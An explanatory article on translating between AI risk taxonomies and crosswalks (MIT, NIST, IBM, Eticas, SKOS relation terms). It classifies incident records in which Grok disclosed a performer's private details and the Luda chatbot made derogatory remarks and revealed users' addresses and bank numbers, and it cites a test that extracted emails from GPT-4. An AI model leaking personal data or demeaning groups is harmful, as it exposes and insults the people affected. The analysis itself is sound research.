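# What is lost when AI risk taxonomies are translated into one another

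## AI risk taxonomies and why people map between them

An AI risk taxonomy is a set of defined categories for sorting the risks, threats, harms or incidents associated with AI. Governments, standards bodies, companies and university groups have each written their own. In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) extracted 1,725 risks from 74 taxonomies and frameworks, and noted that these may use the same word for different problems or different words for the same problem. A mapping, also called a crosswalk, is a table that links the categories of one taxonomy to those of another. People build mappings so that they can interpret material sorted under one taxonomy using the categories of another.

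### One record under several taxonomies

In February 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok reportedly gave out, without being asked, the legal name and birthdate of an adult performer who had worked to keep both private. She said that impersonation accounts and reposts of stolen content under her legal name appeared afterwards. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near-harms from AI, lists the case as *Incident 1443*. A report like this is a record, meaning a single item that somebody has classified. Test questions in a benchmark and diagnoses in a hospital file are also records.

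The entry carries labels from two schemes in the MIT AI Risk Repository, which Slattery and colleagues built. The first scheme sorts cases by effect and places this one in subdomain 2.1, "Compromise of privacy by obtaining, leaking or correctly inferring sensitive information". The second sorts them by origin and labels this one as something an AI did unintentionally after deployment. A program chose both labels. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a separate monitor. OECD's *Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals* (2025) covers a related case in which Grok disclosed home addresses, phone numbers and emails. That entry gives the harm type as "Human or fundamental rights" and lists five principles, including privacy and accountability.

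For other taxonomies, somebody has to infer the label. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), who work for the AI audit company Eticas, linked their category for leaks of personal data to categories in seven other frameworks. By their links, the Grok case would go under "Data Privacy" in the generative AI profile of NIST, the US standards institute, and under "revealing personal information in output" in IBM's AI Risk Atlas. In AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, it would go under control A.6, "Prevent PII leakage" (PII is personally identifiable information).

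All of these labels are defensible, but they differ a good deal in what a reader can recover from them. "Human or fundamental rights" would cover both a wrongful arrest and a leaked birthdate. MIT's subdomain is narrower, though it still groups a model that repeats an address with one that correctly guesses something private. IBM's category, at least as worded, excludes the guess. This difference in how finely taxonomies divide their subject is called granularity, and it is the easiest difference to see, though probably not the most troublesome.

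### The main taxonomies and their sizes

Some taxonomies are general catalogues of what can go wrong. The MIT repository is the largest. AIR 2024 is an academic list of the risks named in eight government regulations and sixteen corporate policies. NIST AI 600-1, the profile mentioned earlier, is also a general catalogue, as are the taxonomies from IBM and Eticas, companies that help clients manage or audit AI systems.

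Some lists are written for security work or testing. OWASP, a volunteer community for software security, publishes a "Top 10" for applications that use language models and another for AI agents, which are systems that plan and act through software tools. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs benchmarks, wrote AILuminate's hazard categories to sort test prompts.

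Other taxonomies are designed for classifying incidents. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has a framework that separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm. The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy (GMF) covers a system's purpose, the technology it used and the probable technical cause of its failure. Its users mark each label as "known" or "potential", since outsiders can seldom be sure of a technical cause. AIAAIC, another public collection of incidents, has its own harm taxonomy.

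The sizes below come mostly from Galdon Clavell and colleagues and from *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026). The latter paper surveys the field before building a vocabulary for European law.

| Taxonomy | What one entry is | Size |
|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Repository | A risk from an earlier framework | 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, in 7 domains and 24 subdomains |
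| AIR 2024 | A risk type from a law or company policy | 314 types, in four tiers |
| Eticas | A risk that one test protocol can assess | 70 subcategories, in 21 sub-groups and 10 categories |
| NIST AI 600-1 | An area of generative AI risk | 12 areas |
| IBM AI Risk Atlas | A risk, with an explanation and often an example | 5 top categories, each with several dimensions |
| MLCommons AILuminate | A hazard that test prompts probe | 12 categories in its first release |
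| OWASP Top 10 lists | A security risk of an application | 10 in each list |
| MITRE ATLAS | A technique of attack | Techniques under tactics; the number grows with new releases |
| AIAAIC harm taxonomy | A type of harm | 69 subcategories, in 9 categories |
| CSET | A type of harm | 10 types in the version that MIT's incident tracker uses |
| GMF | A goal, a method or a technical failure | Three separate sets of labels |

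MIT's 1,725 is a count of extracts. Galdon Clavell and colleagues point out that equivalent ideas from different frameworks stay in the repository as separate entries. Anyone who maps "to MIT" normally maps to the 24 subdomains, which the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* briefly defines.

A difference in size can also mean that one category needs many links. A link is one row of a mapping, and it gives the relation, such as "same" or "broader", between a category in the source (the taxonomy translated from) and a category in the target (the taxonomy translated into). If AIR 2024 and NIST AI 600-1 covered exactly the same ground, the average NIST area would have to take in about 26 AIR types (314 divided by 12). A mapping from NIST to AIR would then be one-to-many, because one source category would need many rows. When several source categories share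 several targets, the mapping is many-to-many. A person can always translate fine categories into coarse ones by discarding detail, but translating coarse categories into fine ones requires detail that the mapping does not contain.

### Four ways of organising the same ground

The categories in two taxonomies of equal size can still overlap without matching. Galdon Clavell and colleagues found four organising principles among the 18 frameworks to which they had mapped their own.

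Most general catalogues group risks by what can go wrong, such as loss of privacy, discrimination or misinformation. MIT's domains, AIR 2024 and NIST AI 600-1 do this, as does Eticas, because auditors plan their tests by type of problem. A taxonomy may instead follow the stages of a system's life, from data collection through training to use. This suits developers, who want to know what to check at their current stage. China's standards committee TC260 groups risks by source. Its framework separates risks inherent in the technology, risks in its application, and "derivative" risks, which are the wider consequences that follow. The OECD and the Council of Europe start from principles such as transparency or accountability, on which governments with different laws can agree.

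The Grok case shows how differently these principles classify the same case. By type of problem, it falls into a single category, privacy. By life cycle, it belongs to the period after release, although the decision that made it possible may have been made during training. By source, its category depends on whether one blames the model or the way xAI deployed it. By principle, the OECD's entry for the related case has five labels. Mapping "privacy" to any one of those five would be correct but would lose the other four.

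The four principles are useful for sorting frameworks, but not every framework fits neatly under one of them. Galdon Clavell and colleagues put IBM's Atlas under life cycle. In *AI Risk Atlas*, Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues (2025) describe their grouping as based on where each risk originates: in the input, in inference (the running of the model), in the output, or outside the technology. Both descriptions are fair, since "input" and "output" are both places in a system and steps in time. Galdon Clavell and colleagues also put the functions of NIST's general risk management framework (govern, map, measure, manage) under life cycle. This is harder to accept, because those functions are activities of an organisation, and a company may carry out all four at every stage.

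Eticas mapped its taxonomy to TC260 only at the category level, and only for four categories, because the two frameworks divide AI risks differently. A finer mapping would have required making up correspondences.

### Causes, mechanisms, harms and controls

Taxonomies can differ in what kind of thing their entries are, as well as in how they group them. A harm is damage to somebody, such as the loss of privacy, money or a job. A risk is a harm that may happen. A mechanism is the concrete way a harm comes about, for instance when a model repeats text it memorised in training. A cause lies further back, such as a developer's decision to train on private messages without removing the names. A control is something people do to prevent or limit the harm, like filtering the model's output.

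An older record, *Incident 106* in the AI Incident Database, contains all four elements (harm, mechanism, cause and missing control). It concerns Luda, a Korean chatbot from Scatter Lab that made derogatory remarks about lesbians, Black people and people with disabilities. According to an article in the database, Luda also sometimes answered with names, addresses and bank account numbers, probably from conversations that people had submitted to the company's counselling apps. South Korea's government penalised Scatter Lab for using some 9.4 billion messages from about 600,000 people without prior consent. In another report in the database, critics added that the company had not deleted or encoded users' names, phone numbers and addresses. The harms are insult and the exposure of personal details. The likely mechanism is a model repeating its training text, the cause is the use of uncleaned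 messages, and the missing control is deleting or encoding personal details.

The MIT subdomain on this record, however, is 1.2, "Exposure to toxic content". The AI Incident Database also shows a "yes" in CSET's field for "special interest intangible harm", which does not distinguish the insults from the leaks. Anyone who counts privacy incidents by MIT subdomain will miss Luda. A mapping from MIT's taxonomy to a third one cannot recover the privacy harm, however good its links are, because the MIT label omits it.

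The cause can't be worked out from the harm either. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 657* describes the exposure of ChatGPT conversations that included login credentials and personal data. OpenAI attributed the exposure to the takeover of a user's account. The record has the same subdomain as the Grok case, 2.1, but it lists both the responsible entity and the intent as "Other", while the Grok record lists them as "AI" and "unintentional". A table that links harms to causes therefore could not have predicted which cause labels each record gets.

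Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. GMF and MIT's causal taxonomy classify why an incident happened, while CSET's framework and MIT's domain taxonomy classify what harm it did. They consider this variety healthy because the schemes answer different questions and a database can use several side by side, which seems right. But mapping a causal taxonomy to a harm taxonomy also means making claims about which causes tend to produce which harms, and those claims need evidence from incidents. For generative AI, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues built a taxonomy of failures and used 499 publicly reported incidents to link it to harms.

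The hardest list to translate is one that mixes causes with harms. Galdon Clavell and colleagues criticise catalogues that list "dataset bias" alongside "discriminatory outcomes" and "lack of team diversity". Suppose a hiring tool rejects qualified women, the training data were skewed, and the team that built it was all male. One person could file the case under dataset bias and another under discriminatory outcomes, and both would be correct. All three entries can link to MIT's subdomain 1.1, "Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation", so the case reaches the right subdomain whichever entry was used. In the other direction, 1.1 leads to three entries, and its label gives no basis for choosing among them. Even before translation, the count for "discriminatory outcomes" omits any such cases that people filed under their causes.

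Keeping the kinds apart is difficult. Galdon Clavell and colleagues make the separation their central design rule, yet they give "unrepresentative training data" as an example of a cause and the nearly identical "dataset bias" as an example of a mechanism. They reasonably decline to equate a harm with a process control in the ISO management standard, because a harm and an activity are different things, but they record their leak category as an exact match for AIUC-1's "Prevent PII leakage", which is a control. MIT's domains also mix kinds. Most name an effect, but the fourth is "Malicious Actors", so a blackmailer who extracts somebody's secrets from a chatbot fits 2.1 by what happened and 4.2, fraud and targeted manipulation, by who did it.

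In *Risks vs. Harms*, Pownall and Kanayama (2025), who both work with AIAAIC, found similar mistakes elsewhere. For example, a Microsoft taxonomy lists "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm, though a missing fail-safe is a missing control. They also object to using "risk" and "harm" interchangeably. The distinction matters for mapping because a list of risks covers what could happen, while an incident record covers something that has happened or, under some definitions of an incident, nearly happened.

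### What people use mappings for

Organizations usually map between taxonomies for the reason Bagehorn and colleagues give: a company may want to adopt a new taxonomy without relabelling the systems, tests and documents it has already labelled under an old one. Mapping every pair among 74 taxonomies directly would take 2,701 tables. If one of them serves as a hub taxonomy to which all the others are mapped, 73 tables are enough, but translating between any two of the others takes two steps. MIT's repository is an obvious candidate for the hub.

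In some uses of a mapping, a poor link does little harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* presents a website where a researcher can pick a subdomain and see the relevant risks, incidents and governance documents side by side. A poor link there wastes only a little of the researcher's time. Three other uses depend more on each link being accurate.

People map between taxonomies partly to compare counts, for example to see whether privacy incidents are rising or whether two databases agree on what is common. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* reports that 329 of the 426 incidents in the domain of malicious actors concern fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. To compare that figure with one from a database that uses other categories, somebody has to recode the records, giving each a category in the target taxonomy either through a mapping or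 by reading the record again. If the mapping puts records in the wrong category, the counts change even though the incidents have not. In a time series, a jump or change of slope caused this way is called a trend break. Even a renumbering can cause one. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page uses an older version of the taxonomy in which fraud is 4.3 and cyberattacks 4.2, while MIT's current page has them the other way round, so a table that matched categories by number would count scams as cyberattacks.

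The standard check is double coding, in which people sort the same records independently under both taxonomies and compare the results. From this they can compute a comparability ratio for each category:

comparability ratio = count under the new taxonomy ÷ count under the old taxonomy, on the same records

If 40 of 200 records count as privacy cases under the old taxonomy and 50 of the same 200 do under the new one, the ratio is 1.25, and an apparent 25% rise in privacy cases at the changeover is an artefact. Even a ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee that the category contains the same records, since ten may have left while ten others came in.

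People map between taxonomies to claim coverage, meaning that a test suite, a set of controls or a taxonomy addresses some share of another taxonomy's categories. Researchers also use these mappings to look for gaps. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) announces a joint project with MIT that mapped over 1,000 governance documents to several taxonomies, to see which risks and other subjects the documents deal with. A coverage claim can mislead even when the count of records is accurate, because one narrow item is enough to mark a broad category as covered. For example, a test suite that only checks whether a model repeats email addresses has a legitimate link to MIT's category 2.1, but it doesn't test whether the model can infer a person's private affairs, which 2.1 also includes. The share also depends on the target taxonomy. A suite that touches six of NIST's 12 areas covers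 half of that list, but perhaps a small fraction of AIR's 314 types.

**Reusing compliance evidence.** A company that has tested its system for one standard would like to reuse the results for others. Galdon Clavell and colleagues map the leak of personal data to seven frameworks and claim that this one risk therefore "discharges evidence against all seven regimes at the conceptual level". Their example is a set of published benchmark results for GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4. The testers put email addresses into the model's input and then tried to extract them. The model disclosed none when the input included no example of a leak, 51% with one example and 84% with three.

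That is solid evidence about one mechanism in one model. It does not show whether the model reveals personal data it memorised in training, which Eticas tests separately and grades more strictly. It is also more relevant to some of the seven frameworks than to others. Galdon Clavell and colleagues describe AIUC-1 as mainly concerned with whether an organisation's safeguards exist and operate, so a leak rate is only part of the evidence its auditor needs. They link the leak category to Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act, on confidentiality attacks, which they mark as narrower than the category. The article may not cover a leak like Grok's, which no attacker provoked. "At the conceptual level" is therefore an important qualification, because even if all the links are correct, an auditor under any of the seven frameworks may still ask for a different test.

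## Stating how two categories are related

Anyone who links two categories has to decide how they are related. "Privacy leak" and "data privacy" are clearly related, but to move records between them, a mapper also needs to know whether every privacy leak belongs under data privacy and whether everything under data privacy is a privacy leak.

The most exact way to state how two categories are related is to treat each as the set of incidents, test questions or documents that a careful coder would put in it. The set should include possible records as well as existing ones. If every leak in a database so far came from a chatbot, "leaks" and "chatbot leaks" contain the same existing records, but a leak from a search engine would belong only to "leaks".

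### Five relations between two sets

Suppose that category A comes from the source taxonomy and category B from the target, and that neither is empty. A record can fall in both categories, in A only or in B only, and the relation depends on which of these three regions are empty. If no record can fall in both, the categories are disjoint. If some can, there are four possibilities:

- A and B are equal when nothing falls in A only or in B only.
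- A lies inside B when nothing falls in A only but something falls in B only.
- A contains B when nothing falls in B only but something falls in A only.
- A and B overlap when all three regions contain something.

Two categories can be related in only five ways: they can be identical, the first can lie inside the second, the second can lie inside the first, they can partly overlap, or they can have nothing in common. IBM's "revealing personal information in output", for example, lies inside MIT's subdomain 2.1, which also includes correct guesses about private information. A program can give every record in IBM's category the label 2.1, but somebody has to read a 2.1 record to find out whether it belongs in IBM's category. A category for privacy harms and a category for attacks on AI systems partly overlap. An attacker's extraction of home addresses from a model belongs in both, Grok's unprompted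 disclosure of a birthdate belongs only under privacy, and an attack that crashes a system belongs only under attacks. When two categories partly overlap, a program can't automatically convert either label to the other.

"Overlap" is also the vaguest of the five. If A has 200 records, B has 100 and 90 are in both, then 45% of A is in B and 90% of B is in A. The same word describes two categories that share a single record out of thousands.

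People tend to call two categories equal too readily. The best evidence comes from ontology matching, the branch of computer science that links formal descriptions of the same subject. In *A consensual dataset for complex ontology matching evaluation*, Thiéblin, Cheatham and colleagues (2020) worked with three descriptions of how academic conferences are organised. They started from a set of links that researchers had long used as the correct answers when testing matching software. They removed five equalities, added four and changed seven others to containment. In one set of links, "information for participants" was equated with "programme brochure", although a brochure is only one kind of information for participants. Seven changes to containment is a lot, given that the final set has only 42 one-to-one equalities. Some of the trouble came from ambiguous definitions. A "reviewer of a paper"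 may be somebody who reviews it or somebody whom the organisers have assigned to review it, and the two differ whenever an assigned reviewer doesn't complete the review.

### Two vocabularies for writing the relation down

The most common terms for links between taxonomies come from SKOS, the Simple Knowledge Organization System. W3C, the body that sets standards for the web, published it in 2009 for thesauri, subject headings and similar lists. W3C's *SKOS Reference* defines five kinds of link:

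- **A exactMatch B.** A user can be highly confident that either one will do in place of the other in many different search applications.
- **A closeMatch B.** The two are similar enough to be interchangeable in some search applications.
- **A broadMatch B.** B is broader than A.
- **A narrowMatch B.** B is narrower than A.
- **A relatedMatch B.** The two are associated, but neither is broader.

The exact, close and related links hold in both directions. The broad and narrow links are inverses, so "A broadMatch B" implies "B narrowMatch A". "A broadMatch B" means that A has a broader match, B, though it is easy to misread as saying that A is the broader category.

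A machine-readable file from Eticas, which predates the current version of its taxonomy, appears to contain this mistake. It links three neighbouring groups of bias risks to the same area of NIST AI 600-1, harmful bias. The link for "outcome disparities" is a broadMatch, which makes sense because NIST's area covers more than unequal outcomes. The links for "representational harm" and "dynamic and systemic bias" are narrowMatches, which literally mean that each group contains the whole NIST area. But Eticas's definition of representational harm excludes the unequal allocation of resources, which the first link places within the NIST area. An editor probably meant that the Eticas group was the narrower one. A program that followed the links literally would file every NIST bias record under representational harm.

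SKOS terms are looser than set relations. W3C distinguishes exactMatch from a stricter web term, equivalentClass, which means that two classes have the same members, and advises that equivalentClass would usually be inappropriate for SKOS concepts. Its rules also allow "A broadMatch B" and "B broadMatch A" to both hold, which would be impossible if broadMatch meant strict containment. The choice of term still affects what a program can do with a mapping. In an example from Mapping Commons' *How to pick the right mapping predicates*, a program may merge two entries if they are an exactMatch but not if they are only a closeMatch. W3C also lets a program infer from "A exactMatch B" and "B exactMatch C" that "A exactMatch C", which it does not allow for the other four terms.

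NIST has a vocabulary that follows the set relations directly. Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024), in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, set out how to link cybersecurity and privacy documents to NIST's own. One of their mapping styles, "set theory relationship mapping", has five relations.

| How A and B compare | NIST's term | Nearest SKOS term | A record in A | A record in B |
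|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same records | equal | exactMatch | is in B | is in A |
| A inside B | subset of | broadMatch | is in B | may be in A |
| A contains B | superset of | narrowMatch | may be in B | is in A |
| Some records shared | intersects with | none | may be in B | may be in A |
| No records shared | no relationship | none | is not in B | is not in A |

SKOS has no term for overlap, so mappers tend to put overlapping pairs under closeMatch or relatedMatch. It has no term for disjoint categories either, so a missing row may mean that the mapper compared two categories and found nothing in common, or that nobody compared them. Even in a mapping that follows NIST's method, a missing row is weak evidence that two categories are unrelated, because Scarfone and colleagues advise mappers to record only the strongest direct relations in most cases.

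Scarfone and colleagues also require the mapper to give a rationale along with the relation, stating whether the items were compared by wording, by meaning or by the results of putting each into practice. Their example is a pair of nearly identical requirements about managing identities and credentials, one from NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and one from its Privacy Framework. The two intersect when compared by wording, because one mentions "users" and the other "individuals". They are equal in meaning if both words refer to the same people, and NIST's published mapping lists them as equal on that basis. Without a stated rationale, two careful mappers can agree about the facts and still disagree about the relation.

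"Superset" can mislead anyone who applies NIST's vocabulary for requirements to risks. The Cybersecurity Framework calls for organisations to manage and protect physical access to assets, while the Privacy Framework calls for them only to manage physical access to data and devices. NIST lists the first requirement as a superset of the second because it contains more. But fewer organisations will satisfy the first, so the set of organisations that comply with it lies inside the set that comply with the second. NIST's usage is consistent, since it compares what the requirements contain, but a risk category covers more records when it has fewer conditions.

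Set relations work poorly between different kinds of thing. Eticas's category for leaks of personal data and AIUC-1's control "Prevent PII leakage" share no records, because an auditor's finding about a filter is not a leak. The table would therefore give them "no relationship", even though the control is meant to prevent such leaks. For these cases Scarfone and colleagues offer another style, in which one item "supports" another if it helps achieve it. The mapper can add whether the first item is one of several ways to achieve the second, an integral part of it, or a prerequisite for it. This style suits a control that serves a security goal, but it doesn't quite suit a control and the harm it is meant to prevent, where a mapper would need something like "helps prevent". Scarfone and colleagues acknowledge that their styles do not cover every case, such as linking the parts of a technology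 to threats and countermeasures. They let mappers define their own styles but warn that more styles make mappings harder to combine.

### Fine categories and coarse ones

When the source taxonomy is finer than the target, several source categories often fall within one target category. *Preparing taxonomy mappings*, a tutorial for IBM's open-source library of linked risk taxonomies, shows users how to write a mapping file in which each row gives two categories, a relation, an author, a date and a justification. One example row maps "Violent Crimes" to IBM's category "Harmful output", and another maps "Nonviolent Crimes" to the same category. IBM labels each row "A sample mapping" and gives the source categories placeholder identifiers, so the rows illustrate the file format and are not evidence of IBM's considered view of how crime relates to harmful output.

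Suppose, though, that both categories do lie inside "Harmful output", and that a database has 30 records of violent crime and 70 of nonviolent crime. All 100 records become "Harmful output", and every new label is correct. But somebody who has only the new labels and the mapping can't recover the original split, which could have been 30 and 70, 0 and 100, or anything between. "Harmful output" presumably also covers things that are not crimes, such as insults, so in a larger database a record with that label may belong to neither source category. An analyst can divide the total using an assumed proportion, but this only estimates the two counts and does not show which record belongs to which category.

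Where the finer label still exists, keeping it in a second column preserves the detail with almost no effort. The detail is lost only when somebody stores or publishes the target label alone. If people sorted the records under the coarse taxonomy from the start, they never assigned a finer label, and somebody has to read the records again to add one.

Even the forward step depends on which relation the row uses. IBM's sample row for violent crimes uses relatedMatch, and the one for nonviolent crimes uses seeAlso, a general web term for a pointer to further information. Neither implies that one category lies inside the other, so strictly speaking neither allows a program to relabel anything. To allow that, the rows would need to use broadMatch, and the first category would have to actually lie inside the second.

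A finer mapping isn't always better. Scarfone and colleagues describe a document with 10 high-level concepts, 100 middle ones and 1,000 low-level ones, where mapping all 1,000 may take more time than anybody has and produce detail that users don't want. The mapper can use the set relations to help decide where to stop. If "crime" lies inside "Harmful output", a single row at that level is enough, because everything under "crime" is inside it too. If the two only overlap, the mapper has to look at the subcategories of "crime", since some may fit inside "Harmful output" and others may not.

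### One category and several targets

In most real mappings, some categories link to several categories in the other taxonomy and some link to none. *Uncertainty in Automated Ontology Matching* (2023) describes this as the general case, a "partial many-to-many alignment".

Several rows for one category are harder to interpret than a single row. If a source category A links to both B and C, a record in A might belong in both, in one, or in neither. The relation types remove some of this ambiguity. If both rows are broadMatch, read as containment, every record in A belongs in both B and C. If both are narrowMatch, B and C are parts of A, but A may have other parts.

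A table of pairs can't capture some facts, however carefully the mapper chooses the relations. Suppose B contains records 1 and 3, and C contains records 2 and 4. If A contains records 1 and 2, then A overlaps both B and C, and every record in A has a place in the target. If record 5 is added to A, then A still overlaps both B and C, but record 5 has no place in the target. The table is the same in both cases because it doesn't show whether A lies inside B and C taken together, which is a relation between three categories.

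Ontology researchers call this kind of link a complex correspondence. Thiéblin and colleagues define a simple correspondence as one that matches a single category to another, such as "person" to "human". In a complex one, at least one side is an expression built from several parts. Two kinds from their conference data are especially relevant to risk taxonomies. The first is a union, as when "scientific event" in one description equals "conference" or "conference part" in another. The second is a restriction, in which a category equals the members of a wider class that meet some condition. For example, one description has a category for accepted papers, while another has no such category but records who accepted what, so "accepted paper" equals anything that somebody accepted. Thiéblin, Haemmerlé and colleagues (2020) surveyed methods for finding complex correspondences and note that most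 research has dealt with links between single entities, which can express much less.

A union matters for counting. Suppose a target taxonomy splits MIT's 2.1 into "leaks" and "other privacy violations", and that the two together equal 2.1. With 40 records in the first, 25 in the second and 5 in both, the number in 2.1 is

40 + 25 − 5 = 60

If the mapping has only two narrowMatch rows, the same figures show that 2.1 has at least 60 records. It could have more, because the target taxonomy may omit part of 2.1.

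A restriction can recover detail that a simple pair would lose. MIT's label 2.1 alone doesn't show whether a leak was accidental, but MIT's causal taxonomy has a separate field for intent, which is marked "unintentional" in the record of the Grok case. A mapper could define "unintentional privacy violations by an AI system" as the records labelled 2.1 whose cause labels show that an AI system caused the harm unintentionally. The same approach would help with Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act. Linking leaks to that article as "narrower" is correct, but the link would be more useful if it added the condition that somebody attacked the system.

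Some categories match only a combination of categories from more than one taxonomy. "Discrimination caused by skewed training data" has no equivalent in a list of harms or in a list of causes, but it is equivalent to the overlap of a category from each. *CMOMgen* (Silva, Faria and Pesquita, 2025) makes the general point that simple equivalences cannot fully integrate ontologies that are related but cover different things.

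Computer scientists have languages for writing such expressions, but the mappings from Eticas, IBM and NIST use rows of pairs, each linking one category to one other. In its machine-readable file, Eticas often gets round this limit by inventing a target category. The entry for harmful misuse links to a single NIST category labelled "Dangerous, Violent or Hateful Content + CBRN + Obscene/Abusive" (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons), which is actually three NIST areas joined together. Here the plus sign presumably means "or". In the label "A.2 Policies + A.3 Internal organization", which joins two sets of controls in an ISO standard, it may well mean "and", since a company would need both. A person can usually guess which is meant, but a program has only a single identifier to work with. In the ISO case that identifier is just "A.2", so anyone who looks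 it up in the standard will find only the policies.

### What a close match allows a user to infer

Galdon Clavell and colleagues publish one bias entry in full, which makes it possible to check a real set of links one by one. The entry is "disparate impact on protected groups". They define it as systematically different, typically worse, outcomes for people in protected groups, and include unequal opportunities, worse service for some groups, barriers for disabled people, and unfairness to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. It has ten links to eight frameworks:

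| Framework | Target | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Repository | 1.1, unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | closeMatch |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | 1.3, unequal performance across groups | closeMatch |
| NIST AI 600-1 | Harmful bias and homogenisation | broadMatch |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Harmful bias | closeMatch |
| EU AI Act | Article 5(1)(c), ban on social scoring | closeMatch |
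| EU AI Act | Article 10, data governance | closeMatch |
| W3C Data Privacy Vocabulary | Discrimination | closeMatch |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A.5.2, impact assessment | closeMatch |
| AIR 2024 | Discrimination and bias, protected groups | closeMatch |
| IBM AI Risk Atlas | Output fairness | closeMatch |

Nine of the ten links are closeMatch, one is broadMatch and none is exactMatch. Galdon Clavell and colleagues call this conservative coding "a credibility choice", and it is certainly better than asserting false equalities, but a closeMatch permits very little. By W3C's definition, a search tool may treat the two categories as interchangeable in some applications, but the user must work out which. An auditor who looks up disparate impact could reasonably see documents filed under MIT's 1.1 as well. A closeMatch does not justify relabelling a record, because it does not establish whether either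 category contains the other or the two only overlap. W3C's rules allow a closeMatch and a broadMatch between the same two categories, although they forbid combining an exactMatch with a broadMatch.

The nine close matches cover different relations. MIT's 1.1 includes misrepresentation, such as demeaning stereotypes, which Eticas puts in another group, and Eticas's disparate impact includes poor service for some groups, which MIT puts in 1.3. So disparate impact overlaps 1.1 and seems to contain most of 1.3. The relation to MIT is probably best stated as a union, where a case of disparate impact belongs in 1.1 or in 1.3, but two closeMatch rows can't express that.

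The ban on social scoring is a worse fit. Galdon Clavell and colleagues themselves describe it elsewhere as "a distinct and narrower anchor", which sounds like a narrowMatch, but even that may be too strong. Disparate impact and social scoring probably just overlap. A bank whose model gives women lower credit limits causes a disparate impact but need not run a social score, and a social score could punish people for past behaviour without singling out any protected group.

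The ISO control requires an organisation to assess the impact of its AI systems, so it is not itself a harm. Galdon Clavell and colleagues avoid calling it an exact match for that reason, but the same reason applies equally to calling it a close match, and relatedMatch would fit better. In its older file, Eticas used relatedMatch to link this control to environmental impact, but closeMatch to link it to outcome disparities. The control requires an impact assessment in both cases, and it is hard to see why it should be closer to one harm than to the other.

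The remaining link is a broadMatch to NIST AI 600-1. Galdon Clavell and colleagues explain that NIST's area is broader than their subcategory, so a user can file any case of disparate impact under it. This is the only one of the ten links whose stated relation supports recoding, and it does so in only one direction. Yet their summary of how well the frameworks align counts close matches as strong and broad ones as weaker. That ranking makes sense as a measure of how similar two categories are, but a true broadMatch is more useful than a closeMatch to somebody who has to move records.

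### Mappings that give no relation

Many published mappings record only that two items are related, without specifying how. Scarfone and colleagues call this kind of mapping a "concept crosswalk", though elsewhere "crosswalk" usually means any mapping. They consider it suitable for pointing readers to further information, linking very different kinds of items, or producing a first draft.

The crosswalks for NIST's AI Risk Management Framework pair categories without stating how they are related. NIST hosts one that links the framework's four functions to ISO/IEC 23894, an international standard that gives guidance on managing AI risk. In its two-column table, clause 6.7, "Recording and reporting", appears beside the map, measure and manage functions. This could mean that the clause has three parts, one for each function, or that the whole clause helps with all three. The table does mark whether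 "all" or only "specific" sub-clauses under a heading belong to the mapping. A note also lists clause 6.2, on communication and consultation, as having no counterpart, so users know that somebody considered it and left it out.

NIST's *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005* does something similar for a standard on assessing the impact of AI systems. It divides the four functions into 19 rows and puts a dash in the eight where nothing corresponds. These include all four rows under "manage", which is unsurprising because assessing an impact is different from dealing with it. The other rows are harder to interpret. For example, GOVERN 4, on a culture that considers and communicates AI risk, is paired with clause 5.4, on the timing of impact assessments. A company could schedule its assessments well without having such a culture. The row doesn't show whether the clause is part of the goal, a means to it or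 just a relevant passage.

NIST's *Crosswalk Documents*, the page that lists these tables, warns that a listing does not imply that either document "comprehensively covers the contents of the other". Both ISO tables came from INCITS/AI, an American standards committee, and are useful as guides to further reading.

Publishers also drop relations they have already worked out. Eticas' *Outcome disparities*, a public page from an earlier version of the taxonomy, lists links to nine frameworks but gives no relation for any of them. The company's machine-readable file gives the relations for the same nine links: two exact, four close, two broad and one narrow. On the page, the MIT subdomain that Eticas considered an exact match looks no different from the ISO control on impact assessments. Eticas explained in its notes on version 1.4.0 that it left the match types off the public site and kept the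 full mappings for internal use.

Leaving out the relation loses information that no program can restore, as does replacing a fine category with a coarse one. Scarfone and colleagues point out that anyone can turn a more detailed mapping into a concept crosswalk by deleting the relation types. They add that people who use a crosswalk without these types still have to read both documents in context to understand how the items are related.

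## Drawing the links by hand and by machine

MIT's 24 subdomains and AIR 2024's 314 risk types make 7,536 possible pairs, most of them unrelated. Mappers therefore usually work in two stages. They first pick a few candidate matches for each category, by reading or with a program, and then decide which to keep and how the two categories in each match are related.

### Making one link by hand

Bagehorn and colleagues reproduce IBM's entry for hallucination, which defines the risk as "factually inaccurate or untruthful content" with respect to the model's training data or input. The entry lists two related risks from other taxonomies, NIST's "Confabulation" and OWASP's "Overreliance". Neither name shares a word with "hallucination", so someone mapping the taxonomies has to know the definitions or read them to find these risks.

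Confabulation is nearly a synonym for hallucination. Before calling the two equal, the mapper should look for a record that belongs in only one of them. Under IBM's wording, a model that repeats an error from its training data is arguably not hallucinating, so the mapper has to check whether NIST would count that as confabulation. Overreliance happens when users trust an output without checking it. It makes hallucinations more harmful, but a false output and a user's misplaced trust are separate events, so relatedMatch is probably the most a mapper can claim.

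The mapper then records the relation and the reason for it, ideally with the borderline case that decided the choice. A second person works from the same definitions without seeing the first person's choices, and the two compare results.

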